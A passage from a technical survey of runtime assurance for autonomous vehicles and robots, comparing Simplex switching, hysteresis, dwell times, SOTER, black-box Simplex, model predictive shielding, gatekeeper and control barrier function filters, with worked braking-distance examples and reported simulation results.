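*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) applies the same one-step test to spacecraft docking.

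The rule can be too strict, however. Miller and colleagues' second example is the same three-state system, except that the untrusted controller now moves from trap back to start. It could alternate between the two states forever without crashing. But the backup would still crash from trap, so R still contains only start. The rule therefore keeps the backup in control at every step, and utilization is zero when it could safely be 100%.

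This can happen wherever the untrusted controller is more capable than the backup. Suppose the car is 30 m from the barrier at 20 m/s. A backup that only brakes cannot stop it in time, but a controller that steers might go around the barrier. Whether the rule is needlessly strict depends on what engineers know about the untrusted controller. If they can't be sure that it will steer correctly, they have good reason to keep the car out of that state.

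As a compromise, *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) proposes letting the untrusted controller leave the backup's region if it first demonstrates that doing so is safe. Engineers can then use a less capable backup, but the untrusted controller must demonstrate more in real time. Miller and colleagues instead train a switching policy to use the untrusted controller as much as safety permits.

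### Adding margins for delay and error

The car's recoverable set gives a limit of 40 m at 20 m/s, but a car that began to switch at exactly 40 m would hit the barrier. The decision logic runs only every 0.1 s, and the brakes may take another 0.3 s to respond. In the worst case, the untrusted controller keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² for the whole T = 0.4 s. During this time,

- the car travels 20 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 8.16 m;
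- its speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.4 = 20.8 m/s;
- its stopping distance from that speed is 20.8² / (2 × 5) = 43.26 m.

The limit is therefore 8.16 + 43.26 = 51.4 m. For any speed v, acceleration a and braking rate b, it is

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

Sensor error adds to the distance needed. Suppose the measured speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s and the measured distance by 1 m. A car measured at 20 m/s may be moving at 20.5 m/s. It would then travel 8.36 m before braking, reach 21.3 m/s and need another 45.37 m to stop, for a total of 53.7 m. It may also be 1 m closer to the barrier than measured, so the measured distance must be at least 54.7 m.

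| What the limit allows for | Limit at a measured 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 40.0 m |
| Also a decision period of 0.1 s | 42.8 m |
| Also a brake delay of 0.3 s | 51.4 m |
| Also a speed error of 0.5 m/s | 53.7 m |
| Also a distance error of 1 m | 54.7 m |
| Also a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² | 85.0 m |

Measurement error is easy to handle for the car because being faster and closer is always worse, so engineers need to check only one combination of errors. Many systems have no single worst case. Miller and colleagues describe the general method of taking all the states that the sensor readings allow, predicting where each could go, and checking that every predicted state is within the recoverable set.

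*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes three nested sets. The untrusted controller keeps control while the state is inside the trigger set, which lies within the recoverable set, which lies within the set of safe states. The gap between the trigger set and the edge of the recoverable set must be at least as large as the farthest the state can move during the total delay, including any lag in estimating the state. An estimator that needs several successive readings may give the state as it was when the earliest reading arrived.

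Noise reduction can therefore be counterproductive. Suppose smoothing the car's sensor readings removes both errors but delays the estimate by 0.2 s. The limit becomes 57.3 m, which is worse than the 54.7 m with the noisy readings. Smoothing helps here only if the estimator also corrects for this delay.

Leaving out a delay can be dangerous even if the rest of the proof is correct. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) measures the margin in time and switches to the fallback when the certified time left is no more than one sampling interval, but its guarantee assumes that switching is instantaneous. If the car's designers made the same assumption, they would set the limit at 42.8 m. With the actual brake delay, the car could then hit the barrier at 9.3 m/s (33 km/h).

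Some designs build the delay into the boundary so that the monitor doesn't have to predict anything. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They simulated the backup controller from 11,907 starting states, on 100 random paths each. When it started inside the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from its path. The robot can move at most 0.05 m in one control period, so they subtracted that distance and used the resulting 0.631 m to define a smaller region for the untrusted controller.

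In later simulations with sharp corners, the robot strayed up to 0.936 m. This was within the 1 m limit but well beyond the worst case estimated from the random paths, because those paths had not included such corners. A margin for delay cannot make up for a recoverable set computed under conditions that were too easy.

### Chattering and how to prevent it

The recoverable-set rule needs no separate condition for returning control. It tests the untrusted command in every cycle, and control returns as soon as a command passes. Hobbs and colleagues call this design *unlatched*. It is safe, but it can cause chattering.

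Suppose the car is at its 51.4 m limit, the sensors are exact, and the brakes happen to respond at once. After 0.1 s of braking, the car is traveling at 19.5 m/s, 49.45 m from the barrier. The limit at that speed is 49.17 m, so the untrusted controller gets control back and accelerates. A tenth of a second later, the car is 2.6 m closer to the barrier than the new limit allows, and the brakes come on again, this time for about a second. The car keeps jerking between full braking and acceleration as it approaches the barrier. It never becomes unsafe, but the ride would be very uncomfortable.

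A *latched* design keeps the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. The decision logic must therefore record which controller is in charge. Hobbs and colleagues list possible conditions such as a fixed time under the backup, a particular vehicle configuration, or approval from a human operator who has looked into the problem. Auto GCAS latches temporarily, holding its maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

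#### Hysteresis

*Hysteresis* means using a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. For the car, the brakes might come on at the limit and stay on until the car is 10 m outside it. With brakes that respond at once, reaching that point takes 3.6 seconds and slows the car to 2.1 m/s. Even if the untrusted controller then accelerates as hard as it can, the brakes won't come on again for at least 1.6 seconds. The gap prevents the rapid switching, but the untrusted controller loses several seconds of driving. A smaller gap would return control earlier but allow more frequent switching.

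*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) sets the gap according to how fast the safety margin is changing. Let h be the margin, ḣ its rate of change and η the length of a time step. The main condition for returning control is

h ≥ mη|ḣ|,

so the margin would last for at least m steps if it kept changing at its current rate. The rate may change once the untrusted controller takes over, so this does not guarantee m steps without another switch. Designers could get that guarantee by using the largest possible rate, but the backup might then stay in control longer than they want. The paper accepts a heuristic here because the return condition does not affect safety.

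This reasoning holds as long as the usual safety test still applies to every untrusted command, including the first one after control returns. The 2026 design by Jäger and colleagues uses two backups and returns control when the robot is well inside the ellipse around its path. Their published algorithm then passes the first untrusted command to the robot without testing it. One command lasting 0.05 s is unlikely to take the robot out of the much larger recoverable set, but a complete proof would have to show that it cannot.

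Jäger and colleagues also tried making the robot go further into the ellipse before it returned control. Shrinking the return region to 90% or 80% of the threshold had no systematic effect on how closely the robot followed its path. The certified region extends well beyond the ellipse, so the boundaries for taking and returning control were already far apart. They suggest that the extra hysteresis may be unnecessary.

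#### Minimum dwell time

Another way to prevent chattering is a *minimum dwell time*, which keeps the backup in control for a fixed period. Jäger and colleagues (2025) set this to 12.45 seconds, the longest the backup had taken in simulation to bring the robot back to its path. Most recoveries take less time than the slowest one, so a dwell time chosen this way usually keeps the backup in control longer than necessary.

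The loss of speed was clear on a track with square corners. The learned controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed as far as 1.375 m from the path, so it needed the backup. With the backup available, the largest deviation fell to 0.708 m, but the average speed fell to 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the 0.490 m/s of the backup alone. At about 0.5 m/s, the robot covers 6 m during the dwell time, so one takeover at a corner could last for most of the next straight, which was only 7.5 to 10 m long. On a gently curving track, the combined system was about as fast as the learned controller alone, presumably because the backup was seldom needed.

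A timer can also measure how long conditions have been good, instead of how long the backup has been in control. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) requires the risk to have been acceptable for T seconds before a data-driven controller regains control. If the risk rises again before then, the wait starts over. The paper proves that this change preserves its original convergence result, because it only transfers some states from the data-driven controller to the one that reduces risk.

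A dwell time should apply only to the backup. *Robust output stabilization* (2009), which studies supervisors that switch among several controllers, points out that a system's output can move a long way before a dwell time ends and the supervisor can switch again. This is acceptable when the backup is in control and can keep the system safe indefinitely. But forcing the untrusted controller to stay in control for two seconds could prevent the brakes from coming on in time.

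### SOTER's two-way switching rule

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, made the return of control part of the safety proof. SOTER is a programming framework for robots in which developers supply an untrusted controller, a backup, a safe set, a smaller "safer" set and a decision period Δ. The framework's compiler then generates the decision logic, which applies the following rule once every Δ:

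- If the backup is in control and the state is in the safer set, give control to the untrusted controller.
- If the untrusted controller is in control and any possible sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ, give control to the backup.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The lookahead is 2Δ because up to Δ may pass before the next decision, and up to another Δ before the backup runs. If the car's safe set is the recoverable set and Δ is 0.2 s, the worst possible command is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.4 s, which gives the same limit of 51.4 m as before. SOTER needs only the range of commands the untrusted controller can issue, not a prediction of what it will do.

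The guarantee depends on four main conditions:

- Both controllers run at least once every Δ.
- The backup never takes the system out of the safe set.
- From any state in the safe set, the backup eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From any state in the safer set, no controller can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.

The proof shows that, at all times, either the backup is in control and the system is in the safe set, or the untrusted controller is in control and the system cannot leave the safe set within Δ. Returning control keeps this true because of the condition on the safer set. Taking control away keeps it true because the backup takes over before the system can leave the safe set. The condition that the backup eventually reaches the safer set ensures that the untrusted controller regains control, and is not needed for safety.

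The second condition requires SOTER's safe set to be a recoverable set. But Desai and colleagues describe their drone's safe set as the region that no obstacle occupies. Taken literally, this would include states in which the drone is flying at full speed toward a wall that is too close for any backup to avoid. The proof applies only if the set excludes such states, or if the drone flies slowly enough never to enter them.

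In the drone tests, the safer set contained exactly the states from which the drone could not leave the safe set within 2Δ. The thresholds for taking control and returning it were therefore the same, with no hysteresis. SOTER guarantees the untrusted controller at least one decision period after each return, but no more unless developers choose a smaller safer set. They did so in a separate battery module, which lands the drone when the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing and returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

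A longer period Δ also makes the drone more cautious, because it moves the switching boundary further from the obstacles. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version in which Δ is the number of upcoming waypoints to check. Increasing it from one to two made a simulated drone stay further from the walls.

#### How the drone performed

Desai and colleagues had a drone fly repeatedly between four points. It took an average of 10 seconds with only the untrusted controller, 24 seconds with only the backup, and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. The untrusted controller could collide with obstacles when used alone. SOTER avoided 10 of the 14 seconds that using only the backup added.

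They then simulated 104 hours of flight over about 1,500 km, in a city with known, stationary obstacles and no wind. The untrusted controllers had control more than 96% of the time. A backup took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision logic had issued the command to switch, but the computer had not run the backup in time.

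This violates SOTER's first condition, so the crashes do not disprove the theorem. But they show how much it depends on the computer that runs the software, since the drone crashed about once every three hours even though the switching rule worked as designed. Desai and colleagues believed a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when programs run, would prevent these crashes, but had not yet tested one.

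### Designs that never hand control back

The simplest way to avoid chattering is to switch only once. Berrueta and colleagues analyze a design in which the untrusted controller runs unaltered until a chosen time τ and the backup controls the vehicle from then on. Any switching time is acceptable if the vehicle is inside the certified tube around the backup's planned path at that moment. The design can therefore choose the time that gives the best performance from among those that are safe. If nothing disturbs the vehicle, its distance from the planned path after the switch is at most

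e^(−γ(t − τ)) × its distance at the switch,

where γ is the rate at which the backup brings it closer. If γ were 0.14 per second, for example, this bound would halve about every five seconds. Engineers who wanted to add a return rule could use the bound to estimate when the vehicle would be far enough inside the tube. The researchers also tested the method on a full-size autonomous race car, which it repeatedly recovered from aggressive driving in the rain.

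Making the switch to the backup permanent reduces performance more when the backup has to step in often or the mission is long. In SOTER's simulations, the backup stepped in successfully about once an hour. If those takeovers had been permanent, a 20-minute flight would usually have finished under the untrusted controller, but a day-long patrol would have spent most of its time under the slower backup.

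The reason for the takeover also matters when deciding whether to give control back. If the untrusted controller took a corner too fast, it may be fine on the next straight. If its software is corrupted or a sensor has failed, it may repeat the mistake as soon as it regains control. The vehicle's position and speed can be equally safe in both cases, so a return rule based only on the state would treat them the same way. After a software or sensor fault, Hobbs and colleagues' option of a reset supervised by a human operator makes more sense than an automatic return, provided that the backup can keep the vehicle safe in the meantime.

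## Checking each proposed maneuver while the system runs

Switching at the edge of the recoverable set requires a description of that set, and engineers often can't compute one in advance. A group of 15 aircraft can have 240 state variables, too many to compute the set on a grid, and a drone exploring a building has no map of the walls until its sensors detect them. The decision logic can instead check one maneuver at a time. It adds a backup maneuver to the end of the one the untrusted controller proposes and simulates the combined plan. The plan passes if it never enters the unsafe set and ends in the terminal set. If it fails, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

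Suppose the car is 60 m from the barrier at 20 m/s and the untrusted controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². If it does so for T_S seconds and the car then brakes at 5 m/s², the car will stop after

20T_S + T_S² + (20 + 2T_S)²/10 meters.

This is 57.3 m for T_S = 0.6 s, so the plan passes, and 60.3 m for T_S = 0.7 s, so it fails. Setting T_S = 0 gives the special case of simulating the backup from the present state, as in the implicit safe set.

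A plan that has passed the check remains usable as the car carries it out. After 0.2 s, the rest of the plan is 0.4 s of acceleration followed by braking, and the car will still stop 2.7 m short of the barrier. The system therefore always has a plan that stops the car in time, as long as the model is accurate and the barrier does not move.

### Black-box Simplex: storing a way out

In the usual Simplex design, engineers must verify the backup before deployment. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement by storing plans as lists of commands. They call a list permanently safe if the system stays within its limits while it carries out every command and then repeats the last one forever, whatever disturbances occur. For the car, a suitable list would end with the brakes on. Each cycle has five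 steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a list that should end somewhere safe.
3. The decision logic checks the list. If the list is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored list stays.
4. The decision logic sends the first stored command to the plant and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.
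5. The plant moves to its next state.

By the safety theorem, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a permanently safe list and the decision logic accepts only permanently safe lists. The proof is by induction. Every command comes from the stored list, what remains of a permanently safe list is still permanently safe, and only another permanently safe list can replace it.

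Decision logic that rejected every list would also satisfy the theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the untrusted controller keeps control. That controller's commands always reach the plant if each command leaves some permanently safe list available, the backup finds such a list whenever one exists, and the decision logic accepts it. A backup that misses some safe lists reduces use of the untrusted controller but not safety.

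#### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

In one set of simulations, robots start evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers choose accelerations by numerical optimization, which the researchers cut short to make the controllers unsafe. With seven robots, the backup proposed an unsafe list at the eleventh step, and the stored list took the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the decision logic rejected the proposal ten times, but every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

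However, the test for permanent safety in these simulations can miss later violations. It checks only that the robots keep their distance until the end of the list and that their straight-line paths after that do not cross. Two robots traveling in opposite directions on parallel lines 1 unit apart would pass this test and still come too close later. The backup makes this unlikely by sending the robots outward from the center, but the theorem requires a test that excludes it.

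The second case study, which simulates F-16s flying toward the center of a circle, uses a better test. It accepts a plan only if the aircraft are nearly level and moving apart for the last several seconds. Two aircraft flying straight at constant speed will keep moving apart once they have started to. The backup consists of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers adapted the networks from pairs of aircraft to larger groups and did not assume that they were correct. They compared the networks alone with black-box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 ft apart.

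| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks caused much larger detours. Black-box Simplex let the aircraft come closer to each other because it intervened only when the proposed plan failed the check.

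These aircraft simulations assume that the model is exact. For seven robots with uncertain positions or small random disturbances, the researchers computed reachable sets instead of single trajectories, in about 2 ms or less. The sets grew over time because a stored list doesn't correct for where the robots actually are. A longer list therefore needs larger margins, even if a controller using live measurements could keep the error small.

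### Model predictive shielding: testing one update ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) presents a simpler test for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The decision logic simulates the untrusted command for one step, then the backup for up to N steps. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set before it enters an unsafe state, the untrusted controller acts; otherwise, the backup acts. For the car, each test covers only T_S = 0.1 s of the untrusted command, and the test is repeated every 0.1 s.

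The backup consists of a recovery policy that brings the robot to a resting state and an equilibrium policy that keeps it there. Engineers need a proof only for the equilibrium policy, because the simulation tests the recovery policy each time. The recovery policy can therefore be a neural network too.

When a check fails in shielding, the backup computes its commands from the current state instead of following a stored list. This is safe in Bastani's setting because the dynamics are known and deterministic, so the backup repeats what it did in the last successful simulation. Under random disturbances it may behave differently. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) addresses this case and keeps using a backup it has already started for as long as that backup can still recover the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based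 Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) extends the idea to dynamics learned from data, with a linear backup and an explicit analysis of the model's uncertainty.

Bastani tested the original method on a simulated cart that has to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The learned controller was trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe by itself at that length, so shielding only reduced the distance it covered. On runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, whereas the shielded version stayed safe. A shield without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the invariant set. The formal guarantee does not quite cover this example because Bastani verified the equilibrium policy on a polynomial approximation of the cart's equations.

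Testing only one switching time can be very restrictive. Suppose a road crosses a 20 m stretch of railway where a car may drive but must not stop. The car is 40 m from the tracks at a steady 20 m/s. If it drives on for another 0.1 s and then brakes, it will stop 2 m onto the crossing, so shielding applies the brakes now. Shielding will never let the car cross at any realistic speed, because the predicted stopping point moves only 2 or 3 m per update and must therefore fall on the crossing at some update. But the car could cross safely if it drove on for slightly more than a second before braking, because it would then stop on the far side.

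### Gatekeeper: finding the latest valid switch

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, solve this problem by searching over switching times. An untrusted planner proposes a trajectory for the next T_H seconds. The algorithm simulates a trusted tracking controller that follows the proposal for T_S seconds, then the backup for T_B seconds, and looks for

T_S* = the largest T_S between 0 and T_H for which the plan passes.

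It starts with T_S = T_H and tries shorter times until a plan passes. This plan becomes the *committed trajectory*. If no plan passes, the previous trajectory remains committed. The tracking controller always follows the committed trajectory, so the safety proof uses the same induction as black-box Simplex. The search is fast because it involves only one number. With ten candidate times, it took a median of 3.4 ms in the first tests.

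#### Following a wildfire

Those tests simulated a helicopter mapping the edge of a growing wildfire for 50 minutes. Its target was to fly at 15 m/s, 100 m from the fire. Images arrived only every ten seconds, and the only information the algorithms had about the fire's spread was its maximum speed, 8 km/h. The backup maneuver was to fly directly away from the fire. Agrawal and colleagues compared gatekeeper with the planner alone and with two existing methods: FASTER, which plans safe trajectories over a limited horizon, and a backup filter that continuously mixes the planner's commands with the backup's.

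| Method | Closest distance to fire | Mean distance | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32 m inside | 98 m | 15.1 m/s |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Backup filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s |
| Gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s |

FASTER kept the helicopter out of the flames but let it fly into a pocket, where the fire surrounded it. Gatekeeper could not find a plan with a safe way out of the pocket, so it kept the helicopter from entering. The researchers had to adapt both existing methods because neither was designed for a moving hazard, so the comparison is better evidence of how the methods perform on this task than of how they perform in general.

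#### Wind, sensor errors and getting stuck

Because disturbances can push a robot off its planned trajectory, each check must cover a tube around that trajectory. If the tube has radius R, every point of the plan must be at least R from the unsafe set. This is enough for safety, but it can leave the robot stuck. A plan may end exactly R from a wall while the robot's estimated position is slightly closer. Any new plan has to start from the estimated position, so it fails the check immediately. To let the robot move again, Agrawal and colleagues require the terminal set to be R + r from the unsafe set, where r allows for the error in the estimated position.

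For a quadrotor, the margin R was set to 0.1 m because tracking errors measured in flight were 5 to 10 cm, so it is based on a sample of flights rather than a proven bound. In 15 simulated obstacle courses, gatekeeper caused no collisions and reached the goal in 13. A filter based on model predictive control, which optimizes the whole trajectory at each step, also avoided collisions but reached the goal in ten and usually needed about ten times as much computation. However, the filter flew faster on all five easy courses, averaging 0.90 m/s on one where gatekeeper averaged 0.35 m/s.

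A physical quadrotor then tried to fly through a gap 0.45 m wide. With the required margins, it needed 0.58 m, so gatekeeper committed no new trajectory, and the quadrotor stopped and turned on the spot. To keep the planner from proposing the same gap repeatedly, gatekeeper placed a virtual obstacle on the rejected route. It did this nine times before the quadrotor reached its goal.

#### How much the switch costs

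Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, derive a limit on how much performance the method loses. Let L be the cost per second of deviating from the proposed trajectory. Until the switch there is no deviation, so the total cost of a plan that switches at time t_s and has a horizon ending at t_H is

B = ∫ L dt, from t_s to t_H.

No safe plan can have a negative cost, so the chosen plan is at most B worse than the best one. Suppose the car has a two-second horizon and each second of deviation adds 1 to the cost. With T_S = 0.6 s, B is 1.4. The best plan switches at 0.69 s and has a cost of 1.31, so the actual loss is 0.09. The bound is loose here, but the vehicle can compute it during operation without knowing the best plan.

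If the backup maneuver is optimal, choosing the switching time with the lowest cost gives the best plan overall. This may not be the latest time, because under some cost functions a gentle early detour has a lower cost than a sharp late one. In a simulation of aircraft flying in formation around obstacles and weapons zones, the method found close-to-optimal plans in 1% of the time a general-purpose optimizer took.

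### The 2026 comparison

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues compared shielding, gatekeeper and backup CBFs, which correct commands to keep the system in the implicit safe set. For each method, they examined the states in which it leaves the untrusted command unchanged. Panagou co-wrote both this review and the gatekeeper paper.

The first theorem is that gatekeeper accepts every command that shielding accepts in the same state, as long as gatekeeper's horizon is at least one update long. If shielding accepts a command, then the plan that switches after one update is valid. Gatekeeper also considers that switching time, so it finds a valid plan and accepts the command too. Shielding is thus gatekeeper with a single candidate switching time. The theorem does not prove that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole journey, because the two methods will take the vehicle to different states.

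The result for backup CBFs covers only states where the backup CBF leaves the command alone both at that state and at all nearby states in the implicit safe set. Gatekeeper also leaves the command alone in these states. From such a state, the untrusted controller can run for a short time without correction. The system stays in the implicit safe set during that time, as it would under the backup CBF, so the backup can still recover it afterward and gatekeeper has a valid switching time. The argument fails at the edge of the region where the backup CBF accepts the command, because the filter may have to correct the command immediately after accepting it. The theorem also assumes a continuous search. Software that tries switching times 0.1 s apart could miss a valid time of 0.02 s.

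#### Hallway and highway simulations

The researchers tested the methods in the hallway described earlier, where a fast obstacle as wide as the corridor forces the robot to hide in a recess. Each time the obstacle reaches the far end, it starts again from the left. Shielding and the backup CBF sent the robot back to the recess whenever the obstacle approached, and the robot never reached its goal. With Gatekeeper, the robot hid once, then left when the algorithm found a plan with a valid later switch. The goal also belongs to the terminal set, so a plan may end there.

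The highway task uses an eight-variable car model with realistic tire forces. The car is in a clear lane, another vehicle is in the next lane, and the backup maneuver is to move to the empty lane beyond that one. Driving straight is safe, but the backup is not always available. Shielding and the backup CBF made unnecessary lane changes, while gatekeeper kept the car in its lane.

| Task | Method | Untrusted command kept | Goal reached | Mean computation time |
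|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Gatekeeper | 87.5% of steps | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Hallway | Shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Highway | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |
| Highway | Shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Highway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |

Each figure is an average over five trials with random starting conditions. Checking gatekeeper's candidate times in parallel reduced its computation time to 1.30 ms in the hallway and 2.97 ms on the highway, without changing its behavior.

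Five trials are few, and both tasks include situations where switching later helps. In front of a fixed barrier, gatekeeper would have little advantage over shielding, because a car that can't stop in time now won't be able to after driving closer. Small and large corrections also count equally in the percentages, so a backup CBF that changes a command by 1% counts as intervening just as much as shielding that replaces the command entirely. The backup CBF's failure to reach the goal in the hallway is therefore stronger evidence against it than its 28.8% intervention rate.

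### What gatekeeper has to know in advance

The extra freedom requires longer predictions. Once the car is committed to crossing the railway, braking immediately is no longer safe, so its safety depends on what happens during the next second, including what the untrusted controller does. Shielding and black-box Simplex need only that controller's next command.

Gatekeeper's original design approves a trajectory, which a trusted tracking controller then follows. The planner can change its proposal halfway across the tracks without affecting the committed trajectory. In the review's slightly different version, the untrusted controller keeps running until the approved time ends. This works if the controller is a fixed rule that the computer can simulate exactly, but a neural network that continues to learn, or a human driver, could behave differently from the simulation on the crossing. The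 review's version also switches to the backup as soon as a search finds no valid plan. This is safe with a fixed controller and an exact model, because the rest of the old plan would still be among the candidates. If the planner changes its proposals, the search may no longer include the old plan, so the system must store it.

Forecasts of the surroundings must be reliable for just as long. Gatekeeper's proof assumes that every state classified from sensor data as safe at some future time will be safe then, and that later measurements never reverse that classification. For example, if the monitor predicts that no train will come for ten seconds, a new measurement must not overturn that prediction while the car is on the tracks. In the hallway task, a plan can last up to 22 seconds, so the obstacle's motion must be predictable for that long.

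Engineers can meet this assumption with pessimistic forecasts, but this makes the vehicle more cautious. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the assumed maximum speed of the wildfire to 16 km/h, the helicopter stayed safe, but its mean distance from the fire rose by 37% and its mean speed fell by 19%. A pessimistic forecast can also leave the vehicle with no safe plan. The quadrotor's known surroundings are a block of space extending 2 m to each side, and its plans last up to four seconds. If unseen obstacles could move at 1 m/s, one just outside the block could reach the quadrotor in two seconds, so hovering would no longer be a safe way to end a plan. Battery life also limits hovering, but the original tests did not account for it. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) extends gatekeeper to resources that run down during a mission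 and that the vehicle can renew in certain places.

The search horizon T_H determines how much of the advantage remains. With a half-second horizon at 20 m/s, the car would stop before the railway crossing, as it does under shielding, because no candidate plan would reach the far side. The same can happen with a long horizon if the candidates are widely spaced. Lengthening the horizon takes more computation, but it can't make an unsafe plan pass the check if the forecasts are right, since every plan must still end in the terminal set. The lookahead rules that check only the untrusted controller's path lack this protection.

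### When a check misses its deadline

A late check isn't necessarily dangerous, because each algorithm has a default action. Black-box Simplex abandons the check and sends the next stored command. Shielding can treat a timeout as a failed test and hand control to the backup. Gatekeeper keeps following the committed trajectory. If the monitor froze with the car 60 m from the barrier, the car would brake at once under shielding, or accelerate for 0.6 s and then brake under gatekeeper's stored plan. It would stop in time either way.

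Frequent timeouts would still make the untrusted controller useless. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft need almost a minute to reach the center of the circle. A real system of that size would need faster code or many processors working in parallel.

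A stored plan also doesn't help if the computer carries it out too late, the problem that caused SOTER's drone crashes. The plan removes the need to compute a new response, but a trusted program must still send its commands to the plant. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that a crashing controller can't bring down the operating system the decision logic depends on.

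## Correcting commands instead of switching controllers

The designs described so far choose between complete commands or between complete plans. A correcting filter can send the plant something in between. If the car is 60 m from the barrier at 20 m/s, it doesn't need full braking yet, but it may have to accelerate less than the untrusted controller commands. Control barrier functions (CBFs) are a popular way to calculate the size of that reduction.

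### The barrier condition

The filter needs a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. For the car, h can be the leftover gap used earlier, d − v²/(2b).

The system stays in the set if h never decreases on the boundary, which means that ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. This is Nagumo's condition. It is hard to use directly because it has no effect until the state is exactly on the boundary, where the car would suddenly need full braking. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the solution is to impose a looser condition throughout the set:

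ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks with h, and on the boundary the condition becomes Nagumo's. In the simplest version, α(h) = αh for some constant α. Then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never reaches zero. The function h is a CBF only if every state in the set has at least one available command that satisfies the condition.

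For many machines, the command enters the equations linearly, as in ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, and the filter finds the nearest allowed command by solving

minimize ‖u − u_untrusted‖²

subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 and the actuator limits.

This is a *quadratic program*, a standard optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If the untrusted command already satisfies the constraints, it is the solution, and the filter changes nothing. Hobbs and colleagues call the method active set invariance filtering.

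*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the filtered command varies smoothly enough for the system's equations to have a well-defined solution. It also shows that, under the paper's conditions, disturbances may push the state out of the original set but not out of a somewhat larger one.

### Tuning the filter on the car

While the car moves, d falls at the rate v and v²/(2b) changes at the rate vu/b, so ḣ = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for u gives

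u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The car has only one command to set, so it receives the lower of the untrusted command and this limit. At h = 0 the limit equals −b, so full braking always satisfies it.

Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s and the untrusted controller requests +2 m/s². The filter starts to alter the request when h falls to 28/α. This happens 68 m from the barrier if α is 1 per second, and at 45.6 m if α is 5 per second. An ideal switch with no delays would pass the request unchanged until 40 m. The table shows the command in m/s² that a car at 20 m/s would get at each distance.

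| Distance | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 5 | Ideal switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 m | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 60 m | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 50 m | −2.5 | +2 | +2 |
| 42 m | −4.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 40 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

If the controller keeps requesting +2 m/s², the filter with α = 1 takes about two seconds to lower the command from +2 to −3.8 m/s². With α = 5, the same change takes less than 0.4 s. A small α gives a gentler ride but restricts the untrusted controller earlier, while a large α makes the filter behave more like a switch. Both filters leave cautious requests unchanged, such as one for −3 m/s² at 50 m.

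These distances apply only if the car responds immediately. With the decision period of 0.1 s and brake delay of 0.3 s used earlier, the limit was 51.4 m, so the filter with α = 5 would start too late. Using α = 1 leaves more room, but the formula does not guarantee that it is enough. Designers can build the margin into h by replacing v²/(2b) with the longer stopping distance that includes the delay.

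### When the brakes can't deliver the command

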